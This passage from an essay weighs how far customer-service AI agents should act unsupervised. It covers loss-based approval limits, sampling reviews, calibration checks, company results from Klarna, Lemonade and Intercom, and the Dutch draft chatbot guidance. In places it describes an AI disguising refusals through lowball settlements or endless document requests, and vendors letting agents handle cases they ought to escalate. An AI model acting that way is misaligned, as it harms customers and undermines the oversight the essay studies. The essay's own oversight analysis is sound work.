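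The same arithmetic can show how much to spend on a better review. Suppose a careful review costs $20 and catches 90% of errors. On the refusal of the $3,000 claim, it saves $97.20, or $77.20 after its cost, compared with $52 for the quick review. On the coffee machine refund, it saves only $6.48, so the shop would lose money by using it. The careful review is therefore worth using for the refusal, but the quick one is better for the refund. IMDA similarly suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions could be required to write a justification before they approve or reject them. It also recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, which should make reviews less expensive without making them worse.

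A company that sorts actions by the tool they use also has to sort messages by subject, because some messages can do more damage than a refund. "Does this cake contain peanuts?" and "Where is my parcel?" both call for a short reply and no payment, yet a wrong answer to the first could kill someone. On the invented figures, any message that could cause more than $100 of lasting harm should wait for a person. If an AI does the sorting, its mistakes will let some dangerous messages go out without review.

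### Whose loss counts

The table counts the customer's loss when the insurer wrongly refuses the claim. An insurer that counted only its own money would get a very different answer, because it gains from a wrongful refusal. If policyholders recover 10% of what it wrongly withholds, it keeps an average of $2,700 for each $3,000 claim. If every successful appeal also cost it $1,000 in staff time and legal fees, that would average $100 per wrongful refusal, and the insurer would still be $2,600 better off.

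If the insurer considers only its own finances, it should therefore have people check any payment that could lose it more than $100, but let the AI turn customers away without paying anyone to look for wrongful refusals.

Approval limits for payments have this bias because a refusal pays the customer nothing and so falls below every limit. In a system such as Resolutions, a refund limit alone would never send a refusal to a person. A person would see the refusal only if it counted as a case that needs human judgement, and a company has little financial reason to define those cases broadly.

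Supporters reply that this misuses the rule, because L should include everybody's loss. If the company calculates honestly, the refusal goes to a person long before the coffee machine refund does. IMDA's list of high-stakes decisions also includes final decisions in areas such as healthcare and law, whether an error would harm the organisation or the customer. This defends the formula well, but the company still chooses the numbers, and the customer doesn't see them.

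Lawmakers could make wrongful refusals less profitable by penalizing the insurer for them. But on the invented figures, only one wrongful refusal in ten comes to light, so the penalty for each one discovered would have to exceed $26,000 before the insurer lost money by refusing wrongly, not counting any customers it lost through a bad reputation. Requiring a person to review every refusal would be simpler to enforce and would not depend on the insurer's estimate of anyone's loss.

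The formula also doesn't account for $3,000 meaning more to some people than to others. An insurer that wrongly pays a claim loses a tiny part of its income, while a household that doesn't get the money may live with a rotten floor or borrow at high interest. A company could enter a larger L for the household, but it would be hard to say how much larger, and the AI may know nothing about the household's finances.

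### Small losses that add up

The formula also treats each action as independent, but an AI that misreads a policy will misread it every time. Suppose it decides that anyone whose parcel arrives a day late is entitled to $40 back. After 5,000 of these mistaken refunds, the shop has lost $200,000, even though each refund was well under the $100 limit and the AI may have been wrong in only 4% of all its actions.

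A shop therefore needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each refund. Reavis mentions limits on batches of transactions, and IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, sets both kinds of limit for its payroll. An AI agent there calculates salaries and checks expense claims. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets thresholds for expense claims and caps the whole bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Special hardware checks each of the agent's actions against these limits and blocks any that fall outside them.

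Refunds are harder to cap than salaries because their total varies more. It may triple after Christmas or when a factory ships a bad batch of coffee machines, and a limit based on an ordinary week would then delay refunds that customers are owed. The shop could raise the limit for expected peaks, or let a manager approve the delayed refunds after checking a few.

A limit on the daily total also fails to catch slow faults. Suppose the shop normally refunds $3,000 a day and stops the AI at $5,000. A fault that adds 20 wrongful refunds of $40 a day brings the total to $3,800, so the AI keeps running. After 250 days the shop has lost $200,000, the same as before. To find a fault like this, someone has to check a sample of the refunds that, according to the formula, aren't individually worth a $2 review. Finding one example of a repeated mistake can prevent hundreds more, a benefit the formula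 leaves out.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to cause harm. Suppose someone with a customer's stolen password writes to the shop. The AI changes the delivery address on the account, which is easy to reverse. It records the coffee machine as faulty, which only adds an entry to a database. Then it sends the thief a $180 replacement at the new address. Even if a representative has to approve the replacement, she sees only an ordinary request to send a machine to the address on file.

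Supporters of setting autonomy by the action reply that the whole case should count as the action. The shop could add up everything it gives one customer in a month, which would also stop customers from splitting a $300 refund into six of $50. It could require approval for any replacement that follows a recent change of address. IMDA reports that Tencent has built something similar into CodeBuddy, its AI programming tool. A developer can approve a type of command once, and CodeBuddy then runs it without asking. But if a later command looks the same and adds something riskier, CodeBuddy can require approval again. Such rules help, but each covers only the combinations someone at the company has thought of.

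Splitting the work among several AI agents creates further problems. IMDA imagines one agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another that blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue. Both can follow their rules and still conflict. If the first promises a customer $180 and the second then blocks the payment, the shop breaks its promise and the customer has a new complaint. The shop can avoid this by applying the approval limit to promises as well as payments.

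### Setting a limit without knowing the numbers

Few companies know how often their AI is wrong or how many of its errors their reviewers catch, and it is easy to mistake other figures for these rates. For example, Wheatley reports AWS's claim that its software is more than 90% accurate at recognising why a customer has got in touch. That figure does not directly show how often the refund that follows is correct. The share of a loss that anyone recovers is often just as uncertain, especially when no one appeals a refusal.

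Horvitz partly answered this problem by pointing out that designers or users can set a threshold directly, without estimating every value, and that their choice then implies some set of values. A manager can use this to test a limit that someone has picked by feel. If a review costs $2 and the company can't recover money paid out by mistake, the $1,000 limit in Reavis's example is right only if p × q is 0.2%. That would be true if the AI is wrong once in 250 cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, or if it is wrong once in 50 and they catch a tenth. If the manager believes neither description, the limit should probably change.

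The product p × q is the share of the AI's actions that are wrong and that reviewers stop. A shop that already reviews its refunds can measure this share without knowing p or q separately. If reviewers rightly stop 2 refunds in every 100, p × q is 2%, and each review of a $180 refund saves $3.60 on average.

The shortcut shows whether the present review is worth its cost, but not why. As with Alibaba's unedited drafts, reviewers may make no corrections because the AI is good or because they read carelessly. The shop can safely drop the review if the AI is good, but should repair it if the reviewers are careless. IMDA recommends that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change the AI's actions and how long they take over each one, and warns that a low rejection rate or a short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. To find out which explanation is right, the shop could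 have a second person recheck some approved refunds more carefully, or add a few deliberate mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers find.

Once the shop stops reviewing small refunds, it stops collecting these figures. This is a reason to start with a limit of zero, so that a person approves every refund, and raise it in steps as evidence comes in. IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually and continuing to monitor them. Going from $0 to $25 to $100 takes some staff time at first, but if the AI is wrong about one refund in five, the shop finds out while a representative is still checking those refunds.

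The company also needs to be able to lower the limit again. A new returns policy, a new model or a new kind of fraud can make last month's error rate irrelevant. Reavis suggests that an AI that normally acts within boundaries could automatically need approval for every action when the company detects something abnormal. The company would then need enough representatives on duty to take over the queue, but after two years of automating its refunds, it may no longer employ them. When no reviewer can be reached, IMDA recommends blocking the action by default. This delays refunds that customers are owed, but it also prevents wrongful refusals from going out.

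Commercial pressure will mostly push limits upwards. According to Wheatley, the AWS tools that grade AI agents can identify those that hand too many cases to people. This is useful if the agent is escalating parcel questions. But a manager who sees a weekly count of handoffs, and no count of mistaken refunds, will find it easy to justify raising the refund limit from $100 to $200. To judge the change fairly, the manager also needs to know what happened to the refunds between $100 and $200 that nobody approved.

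## The case for letting the system act and checking afterwards

A manager can check how the AI handled refunds without human approval by reading a sample from the records. Some people would make this the main way to supervise a customer service AI. The AI would reply to customers, make payments and refuse requests immediately. Staff would later read a sample of its cases, look into anything unusual, and take over the cases it escalated.

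### Why a sample might be enough

The argument for checking afterwards starts with the number of conversations. Klarna (2024), a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, reported that its AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or about 77,000 a day. If approving each one took a minute, the work would take about 160 people working eight hours a day. Supporters of later review think a company that won't hire that many people would make better use of its few representatives' attention by having them read a small share of the conversations carefully than by having them rush to approve every one.

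Companies already let human representatives send most replies without approval and check their work afterwards. A supervisor listens to a few of their calls each month and looks into complaints. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* points out that representatives make mistakes too, so it makes sense to compare the AI's error rate with theirs rather than with zero. If representatives misstate the returns policy in 3% of replies and the AI does so in 2%, customers are better off with the AI even if nobody checks its replies first, provided its mistakes are no more serious.

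Sampling may work even better on an AI than on people. Two hundred representatives can misunderstand a policy in many different ways, and correcting one does not correct the others. An AI repeats the same mistake, so one correction can prevent the rest.

The slow fault that stays under a daily cap adds 20 wrongful $40 refunds a day to 75 correct ones. A reviewer who reads five random refunds a day has a 70% chance of seeing a wrongful one on the first day and a 97% chance within three days. By then the shop has lost $2,400 instead of $200,000. These figures assume that she recognises a wrongful refund when she sees it.

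The shop can tolerate 60 mistaken refunds, but a reviewer may find a wrong answer about peanuts too late to prevent harm. Anyone who defends checking afterwards has to accept that risk or leave such questions to a person, which means setting autonomy by the type of action in at least some cases.

### Escalation when the AI is unsure

If a person sees most cases only by chance, the AI needs to hand over the ones it can't handle. It can use a confidence threshold to identify them, as Safin and Balta's document-sorting system does.

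This works only if the AI's estimates of its own accuracy are calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 90% of the cases where it gives 90% confidence. A language model can write "95% sure" when the true figure is much lower, so the shop has to test the estimates. Staff can group a few hundred old cases by the confidence the AI gave and count how many answers were right in each group. If the AI was right in only 80% of the cases where it gave 95%, it made four times as many errors as its estimates implied.

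Even a calibrated AI can be useless for deciding which cases to escalate. If it is right 96% of the time and reports 96% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which cases are more likely to be wrong. An overall test can also miss a type of case that the AI handles badly. An AI that reports 95% confidence in every case could look well calibrated if it is right in 99% of parcel cases and 70% of leaking-pipe cases, so an insurer should test each type separately.

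Good estimates would let a company set its escalation threshold according to the amount at stake. In the earlier invented figures, a review costs $2 and catches half the errors. A $40 refund that the shop can't recover should go to a person if the AI is less than 90% sure, and a $180 refund if it is less than about 98% sure. A single threshold for both would waste reviews on small refunds or let too many large ones through without review.

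Some evidence suggests that AI agents stop to ask more often when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but warns that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Asking more often on hard tasks also does not establish calibration, because someone would still need to check whether the agent was right when it carried on.

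An escalated case also has to come with its history. TechTarget recommends including the transcript, the actions the AI has already taken, the reason for the escalation and the name of whoever is responsible for the next step. If the AI has promised the customer $180 for her coffee machine and the representative can't see that, the representative may offer a repair instead.

### How many cases to read

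If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, n cases with no errors put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

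The number of cases a company needs to check hardly depends on how many the AI handles. You can learn about as much from 300 cases when the total is 3 million as when it is 30,000, so sampling takes less time per case handled as a company grows. A company with 30,000 cases a month could spend five minutes on each of 300, which is 25 hours of work. Approving all 30,000 at a minute each would take 500 hours.

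But an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 300 mistakes a month, all of which would have taken effect before anyone reviewed them. The calculation also covers only the errors that reviewers recognise. If they would miss half, finding none in 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2%. But later reviewers have one advantage over approvers, because they can see what happened next. For example, the customer may have written back to say that the reply was about somebody else's order.

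A random sample also provides very little information about rare kinds of case. If 60 of the month's 30,000 questions are about allergens, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the cases into kinds and sampling each kind separately. The table shows one possible plan for the shop, again with invented volumes.

| Kind of case | Cases a month | Average number in a random 300 | Number to read under the plan | Error rate if reviewers find none |
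|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel question | 27,000 | 270 | 150 | Below about 2% |
| Small refund | 2,700 | 27 | 300 | Below about 1% |
| Refusal of a refund | 240 | 2.4 | All 240 | Zero for that month |
| Allergen question | 60 | 0.6 | All 60 | Zero for that month |

The plan takes 750 reviews, or about 63 hours at five minutes each. Suppose reviewers find no errors in the parcel and allergen questions, 9 in the refunds and 24 in the refusals. That is 33 errors in 750 cases, or 4.4%, which overstates the AI's error rate because the plan deliberately includes many refusals. Weighting each kind of case by its volume gives an estimated error rate of 0.35% for the month.

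One refusal in ten was wrong, but the overall error rate was only 0.35% because there were so many parcel questions. A shop that reported only the average would have no reason to check the refusals separately.

### Scoring, logs and a way to turn the AI down

Automatic scoring can cover every conversation, not just the sample that people can read. A language model grades each conversation against a checklist, which might include whether the reply matched the returns policy and whether the payment matched what was promised. TechTarget reports that Zendesk, which makes customer service software, has previewed tools that score conversations handled by both AI and human representatives.

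Suppose the AI gets 100 of 10,000 conversations wrong. An automated scorer flags 80 of those and also flags 5% of the correct ones, which adds 495. Reviewers who read all 575 flagged conversations find 80 errors, while 575 random ones would contain about six. But the 20 errors the scorer missed may have something in common. If it checks replies against the same outdated policy file the AI used, it will pass the same wrong answer every time. Reviewers therefore still need to read a random sample of the conversations the scorer passed.

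Later review also needs a log of each action, including what the AI read, which version of the policy it applied, which tools it used and what it told the customer. An insurer that finds one wrongful refusal could then search for every claim the AI attributed to a slow leak and refused under the same version, and reopen them all. That would help the policyholders who never appealed, but the log gives the insurer no financial reason to do it.

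The last component is a switch like the one Reavis suggests, which returns the AI to prior approval when something goes wrong. Reviewers might use it whenever they find two errors in a batch of 100 refunds. An AI that is wrong once in 25 refunds would trip this switch in 91% of batches. One that is wrong once in 200 would trip it in 9%, and the shop would then delay refunds unnecessarily. Waiting for a third error would reduce the false alarms but let real faults continue for longer. Reviewing a batch takes time, so the shop can also watch for faster signals, such as a jump in refunds per hour.

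### How people supervise agents in practice

In the same study, Anthropic looked at how much people supervise AI agents in general, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a piece of software, such as searching a database or sending an email. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call from its context. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

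These figures are rough. Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involvement, but sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a company may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the actions may also have been tests with no real consequences.

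The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, not of cases, so it is less reassuring for customer service than it sounds. An AI agent might look up an order, a courier record and the returns policy, then email the customer. Only the email is irreversible, which is one call in four, but every case handled this way includes an irreversible step.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, where users must approve each action by default but can let the agent run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

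Anthropic thinks that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. It concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells these agents and gains if people use them with less friction, but the pattern counts against the idea that people who stop approving have stopped paying attention. It isn't conclusive, because experienced users may interrupt more only because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

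Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample, and customer service for no more than a few per cent. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A shop can't test whether a reply works before a customer reads it. A programmer also asked for the work herself, so she knows what she wanted and can see when it is going wrong. A customer service representative might have to watch hundreds of conversations between the AI and strangers, and each could be over before she noticed a problem.

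The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that people who know a tool well may supervise it actively without approving each step. It doesn't show that a representative could stop a bad refund in time. It also found that people seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approval becomes impractical when a task has many steps. That pattern would be worrying at an insurer, which would want its staff to spend more time on a complicated claim than on a change of address.

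### What Klarna, Lemonade and Intercom have reported

Klarna's assistant can manage refunds and returns as well as answer questions, according to OpenAI, which supplies the model. After one month, Klarna announced that the assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats and did the work of 700 full-time representatives. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, gave it satisfaction scores on par with those for representatives, and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries.

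Klarna could count the chats, minutes and repeat enquiries, but it could only estimate the 700 jobs and predict a $40 million improvement in profit. It also said that repeat enquiries dropped because the assistant was more accurate than human representatives. That may be true, but repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a new group of remote representatives and said that customers should always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was still outsourcing work to a few thousand representatives, whom it hoped the new group would eventually replace. Klarna had therefore never stopped using people, and part of the change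 was in which people it used, although many took the announcement as an admission that the AI had failed.

Siemiatkowski soon clarified that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled representative. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, also quotes him admitting that Klarna had not been especially good at phone menus and lists of common questions. Some of the assistant's early success may therefore have come from replacing poor self-service, and a company with better self-service would gain less.

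Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell in the year it launched its assistant, but something else was already reducing them. Fintech Takes (2025) found in the company's share prospectus that these costs were $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. They fell by $47 million in the year before the launch and by $37 million in the year of the launch.

By November 2025 Klarna credited the assistant with the work of 853 representatives and $60 million in savings. CX Dive (2025) reported that quarterly customer service and operations costs had nonetheless risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. The savings could still be real, because active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. But the $60 million depends on what Klarna would have spent without the AI, which nobody can observe.

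Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off representatives with institutional knowledge. If she is right, the layoffs are a particular problem for later review, because reviewers need that knowledge to recognise wrong answers.

On its earnings call that month, Klarna (2025) told investors that it inspects 5,000 customer interactions in detail every week, which helps it find about 75 possible improvements. If 3,000 of those were randomly chosen AI conversations and reviewers marked each one right or wrong, Klarna could test every week whether the error rate was below 0.1%. But it presented the inspections as a way to improve its products, and the AI results it gave investors were about jobs and savings.

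At Lemonade, an American insurer, AI takes 96% of customers' first reports of a loss, and about 55% of claims involve no person at all, according to company disclosures cited in Dimension Labs' *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*. The 55% figure, as Dimension Labs reports it, doesn't separate payments from refusals. Dimension Labs also compared Lemonade's statements about its AI with what customers wrote. It found enthusiastic accounts of payouts within minutes, but serious complaints when customers disputed a decision or escalation failed. People who write reviews are not a random sample, so this comparison can't show how common either experience is.

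Fast payment benefits customers. PYMNTS's *Lemonade and Porch Show AI Is Rewriting Insurance Math* reports that when payments are slow, 38% of car insurance customers are in the lowest satisfaction group. But most of Lemonade's published results concern efficiency. Lemonade stresses that the amount of risk it insures grew by roughly 65% while its headcount declined. It also wants people to judge insurers by the cost of handling claims as a share of premiums. An insurer could do well on both measures while deciding many claims wrongly.

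Financial results also don't show whether the AI decides claims correctly. IMD's *Lemonade*, a business school case study, reports that the company's net loss ratio, roughly the share of premiums that goes on claims, improved from 97% in 2022 to 75% in 2025. Better pricing or customer selection could explain the improvement, but the ratio would also fall if an insurer wrongly refused more claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Lemonade Throws Down the Gauntlet* adds that overhead is perhaps 20% of premiums and claims more than 60%, so an insurer that takes on bad risks will lose money however efficiently it processes claims. To find out whether the AI's decisions are correct, someone would have to reopen random samples of both paid and refused claims.

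Intercom sells companies an AI customer service agent called Fin. When it launched Fin's second version, Intercom reported that the agent resolved an average of 51% of queries. It later reported an average of 54%, with more than 8.2 million queries resolved since March 2023, and more recently an average of 67%, with more than 7,000 teams using Fin. These are Intercom's own counts, and customers might not agree that their problems were resolved.

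Intercom also ties its revenue to resolutions and says this aligns its interests with those of the companies that buy Fin. The arrangement gives Intercom a strong reason to improve the product, but also a reason to let Fin attempt cases it should hand to a person. BTW Media points out that a lower resolution rate may be healthy if the AI escalates risky cases early.

Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* makes the most striking claim, advertising 99.9% accuracy. Even at that rate, 8.2 million resolved queries would include about 8,200 wrong answers. The figure also depends on what counts as accurate, since an answer can match an outdated help page and still be wrong. A buyer could test the claim by checking 3,000 of Fin's answers to its own customers. At 99.9% accuracy the sample should contain about three errors, so ten or more would be strong evidence that Fin is less accurate for that buyer than Intercom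 advertises.

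## The case for keeping refusals and sensitive cases with people

An accuracy rate like the one Intercom advertises counts a refund paid by mistake and a refund refused by mistake as one error each. Supporters of the fourth position think the wrong refusal is usually worse. They would let an AI approve a customer's request by itself but leave refusals to a person. They would also have people handle cases involving debt, illness or bereavement, and they want every customer who asks for a person to reach one.

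If autonomy depends on the action, a retailer might let its AI refuse a refund on a $15 mug, while an insurer might require a person to approve a $3,000 payment for water damage. If people handle refusals instead, the mug refusal would wait for a person, and the insurer's AI could pay the claim unless the insurer also set an approval limit for payments.

### Why a no differs from a yes

If an AI wrongly refunds $180, the company that chose it loses the money, can find the payment in its accounts, and has a strong reason to fix the fault. A wrongful refusal instead costs a customer money, though the customer had no say in how the company set up its software, and the company may even profit, as the insurer did in the earlier invented figures. Supporters conclude that companies will correct overpayments on their own, but that someone has to make them look for wrongful refusals.

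Supporters also think people deserve to hear the reasons for a refusal and answer them before it takes effect. Suppose the insurer suspects the policyholder's pipe leaked for months. A representative could ring her, explain why, and ask if she has any evidence to the contrary. She might mention the phone call that nobody recorded, or find a message she sent a neighbour at two in the morning asking to borrow a mop.

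This position allows an AI to ask the same question and to pay if her answer is sufficient. The case goes to a representative only if the AI would still refuse, and the representative then has her answer on file. The representative can accept a kind of evidence that nobody thought to include in the AI's instructions, or can make an exception and take responsibility for it.

Customer appeals are a weak safeguard if a company lets the AI refuse claims, because few people appeal. A policyholder who is in hospital, or working a second job to pay for floor repairs, is unlikely to spend an evening disputing the meaning of "sudden damage".

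Debt, illness and bereavement need a separate rule because granting a customer's request in these cases can also do harm. Suppose a customer asks her energy company to move her payment date, and the AI agrees, then does so again in each of the next three months. By the fourth time, she owes a great deal and nobody has offered her a repayment plan. The Dutch regulators whose draft guidance is discussed below make a similar point about people in debt who have questions about a bill or a benefit. If these people get no clear answer, "their problems can pile up" (quoted in Dutch in Nieuws.nl's *ACM*).

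Rules for finding such customers are hard to write. The one with the moving payment date never used the word "debt". A modern language model can easily tell "my late husband's account" from "my late parcel", but a bereavement filter also has to identify a bereaved son who asks only how to change the name on a phone contract. A company can catch some of these cases with fixed rules that don't depend on the AI's judgement, such as transferring any customer to a person after two postponed payments. It will miss others, which is one reason supporters want a person to be reachable in every case.

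### What counts as saying no

An AI that is not allowed to refuse claims can still leave a customer with less than she asked for. It could settle the $3,000 claim for $1,200, in effect refusing the other $1,800. It could ask for one more document every week until she gives up. Or it could tell her before she files that "slow leaks are not normally covered" and ask whether she wants to continue. If she then closes the chat, the insurer has no record of a claim or a refusal.

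A company that keeps refusals with people has to define a refusal by what the customer asked for. Any outcome that gives the customer less than that would go to a person, as would any claim that stays open beyond a set time. Abandoned conversations are harder to handle, because most people who leave a chat have found what they needed. Reviewers could read a sample of those in which the customer described a loss but never filed a claim.

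Too broad a definition causes the opposite problem. A customer who wants to return a mug after 400 days, to a shop that accepts returns for 30, will get the same answer from a person, only later. A sensible compromise is to let the AI explain the 30-day rule and offer to pass on a request for an exception, which only a person can turn down. This gives up part of the principle, because a customer who accepts the AI's explanation has in effect been refused by a machine. That seems acceptable for a mug, but it would be a poor way to handle the kitchen floor, where the dispute is over whether the rule applies at all.

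### Mistaken people, slow payments and fraud

Critics point out that representatives also refuse wrongly, because they get tired, dislike a customer, or know that their manager watches how much is paid out in claims. If an AI made fewer mistakes, leaving refusals to people might seem perverse.

But under this rule the AI still sees every claim first, so a valid claim is refused only if both the AI and the representative get it wrong. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 valid claims, of which the AI alone would wrongly refuse 40 and representatives alone would wrongly refuse 80. If the AI pays the 960 it accepts and passes the other 40 to representatives, who refuse their usual 8%, about three valid claims are refused. Those 40 are probably harder than average, so the representatives might refuse half of them, or 20. Even if they agreed with the AI every time, they would refuse 40, the same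 number as the AI alone. A company that has people check its AI's refusals can therefore expect to refuse no more valid claims than the AI would alone, however bad its staff are, as long as the AI stays the same.

This protection costs the insurer money because invalid claims also get a second chance. Suppose it receives 200 invalid claims. The AI mistakenly pays 10 and passes on 190, and representatives mistakenly pay 10% of those, or 19, which costs the insurer an extra $57,000. If representatives wrongly refuse only three of the 40 valid claims, households get about $111,000 that they would otherwise have lost, which looks like a good exchange. If representatives wrongly refuse 20, households get $60,000, barely more than the insurer loses. The case for human review then depends on whether $3,000 matters more to a family without a kitchen floor than to an insurer, which will pass the cost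 on to its other customers. Most people would say it does, though those customers may include families who can barely afford their premiums.

Supporters also reply that having people handle refusals gives insurers a reason not to refuse small claims. An AI can refuse a claim for almost nothing, so an insurer that uses one has little reason not to refuse a $20 claim. If a representative paid $30 an hour spends 20 minutes on a refusal, it costs the insurer $10, which makes disputing small claims much less attractive. But $10 is too little to discourage an insurer from refusing a $3,000 claim.

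Review does delay payment, as critics also object, but only for customers whose claims the AI would otherwise have refused. The AI can still pay the claims it accepts within minutes. Customers with valid claims are better off waiting three days for a yes than getting an immediate no. But those with invalid claims also benefit from a prompt answer, because they may have to borrow for repairs. And an insurer that can't refuse automatically could leave difficult claims undecided. A deadline for decisions would help, especially if the insurer had to pay small claims that it hadn't decided in time.

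Keeping refusals with people need not take much time. If a representative spent ten minutes on each of the 240 monthly refusals in the earlier sampling plan, the work would take 40 hours a month, less than a tenth of the time needed to approve every case.

Fraud is a more serious difficulty. People who know that software approves claims unaided can experiment until they learn what it accepts, and they can now fake a convincing photograph of a broken coffee machine. The AI can pass suspicious claims to a person, but a skilled fraudster's claims will not look suspicious. A partial remedy is to have a person also check a random 5% of the claims the AI finds acceptable. Someone who files a single false claim will probably escape that check, but someone who files 20 has a 64% chance of having at least one checked. The monthly caps on what one customer can receive, described earlier, also limit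 the damage.

These checks also harm some customers. If the AI often flags new customers as suspicious, honest new customers will wait days for money that others get in minutes, even though nobody has refused their claims. An insurer would need to compare waiting times across groups of customers to notice this.

Some insurers already partly do this. Allianz, for example, says it sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. But a company that chooses to keep refusals with people has higher costs than one that doesn't. In EO's *Waarom zijn chatbots bij de klantenservice zo irritant*, a commentator argues that a company that offers good service from real employees risks being priced out of the market by competitors that use chatbots. If so, regulation is more likely than goodwill to preserve human contact.

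### The Dutch draft guidance

Two Dutch regulators have put much of this position in writing. The Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM) enforces competition and consumer law, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) enforces data-protection law. Aleid Wolfsen of the AP summarized their view to EO: "If you sell something, you must also be reachable for your customers. Full stop."

In October 2025 the two regulators called on organisations that use chatbots to always offer people the chance to speak to an employee, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025). In 2026 ACM announced that they were asking companies, researchers and consumers for their views by 17 May and planned to publish draft guidance in the summer. The draft appeared on 30 November.

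Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* lists the draft's five principles along with passages from the text. An organisation should make clear that the customer is dealing with a chatbot, make the chatbot accessible to everyone, ensure its information is correct, provide effective contact with an employee when a customer needs it, and monitor the risks. The last principle includes regular testing and measures against errors, data leaks and discrimination, according to ID.nl's *Chatbots bij de klantenservice*.

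The regulators want organisations to decide in advance which questions a chatbot will not handle. They name complicated or sensitive situations around illness, debt, death and divorce, such as when someone is too deeply in debt to pay the energy bill or wants to cancel a dead relative's phone contract. A chatbot is fine for questions about delivery times and opening hours.

The draft is firmer on human contact. The regulators write that customers must always have a way to reach an employee, for instance through a separate button in the chat. They also want companies to limit how often a chatbot asks for clarification, and to transfer customers before they leave in frustration. Employees need not be available day and night, even if the chatbot is, but customers should get an answer within a time that suits their needs.

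They think the most practical way to find out whether a chatbot is suitable is to let customers choose at the start between it and an employee. That would also make the rule about sensitive topics less strict. A widow who has already explained her husband's death to six companies may prefer to cancel his phone contract by typing at midnight, and someone in debt may find it easier to admit this to software. If the company sends every such customer to an employee during office hours, it takes away that choice.

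The draft is not binding, so a company will not be fined for ignoring it. But some of its principles restate existing law, and a company that ignores those parts could still break the law. Organisations and consumers can comment until 11 January 2027, and a final version will follow.

The regulators have adopted two parts of the fourth position, the sensitive topics and the reachable employee, but not the third, that a person must make every refusal. As Welingelichte Kringen and ID.nl describe the draft, it concerns whom a customer can talk to and does not require a person to make every refusal. A company could follow the advice on human contact while its chatbot refused a $180 refund, as long as the chatbot offered a button marked "speak to an employee".

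Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reported in October that the AP also sees possible risks in debt collection agencies' growing use of algorithms and AI. Every customer of such an agency is a sensitive case under the draft guidance, so a rule that sends debt questions to people would leave almost no inquiries for a chatbot to handle.

### What a working handover passes on

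Letting customers reach an employee helps only if the employee can take over the case. In *Your Bot Just Became a Legal Problem*, Soni, who works for the customer service software company 8x8, recommends that companies check whether the conversation history, account details and data from the bot exchange all reach the employee when a customer escalates. Soni also recommends defined triggers for escalation, so that the bot doesn't keep looping.

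For the household with the damaged floor, the representative would need quite a lot more than a transcript. A good handover would contain:

- what the policyholder is asking for, in her own words, and by when she needs it;
- which identity checks she has passed, so that she doesn't have to repeat them;
- the photographs, the invoice and the policy wording that the AI relied on;
- anything the AI has told her about whether the policy covers the damage;
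- the fact still in dispute, which is whether the pipe leaked slowly or burst.

Companies also have to decide whether to show the representative the AI's recommendation. A note such as "probable slow leak, recommend refusal" saves time, but the representative may then look mainly for reasons to agree. The insurer could show the recommendation only after the representative has recorded a first view. It would then also learn how often the two disagree, which it can't find out if the representative always sees the AI's answer first.

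The representative also needs the authority to say yes. If only a supervisor can approve $3,000, the policyholder has reached a person who can't help her, and she may have to explain herself a third time. Her place in the queue should date from when she first wrote, so that trying the chatbot doesn't make her wait longer.

When a customer has described an illness or a debt, passing on everything can give sensitive details to employees who don't need them. The regulators want chatbots to ask for no more personal data than necessary, and it makes sense to limit what employees share with each other in the same way. The representative who arranges a repayment plan may need to know that the customer lost her job in March, but the courier department doesn't.

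### What the law requires when an AI sends a message

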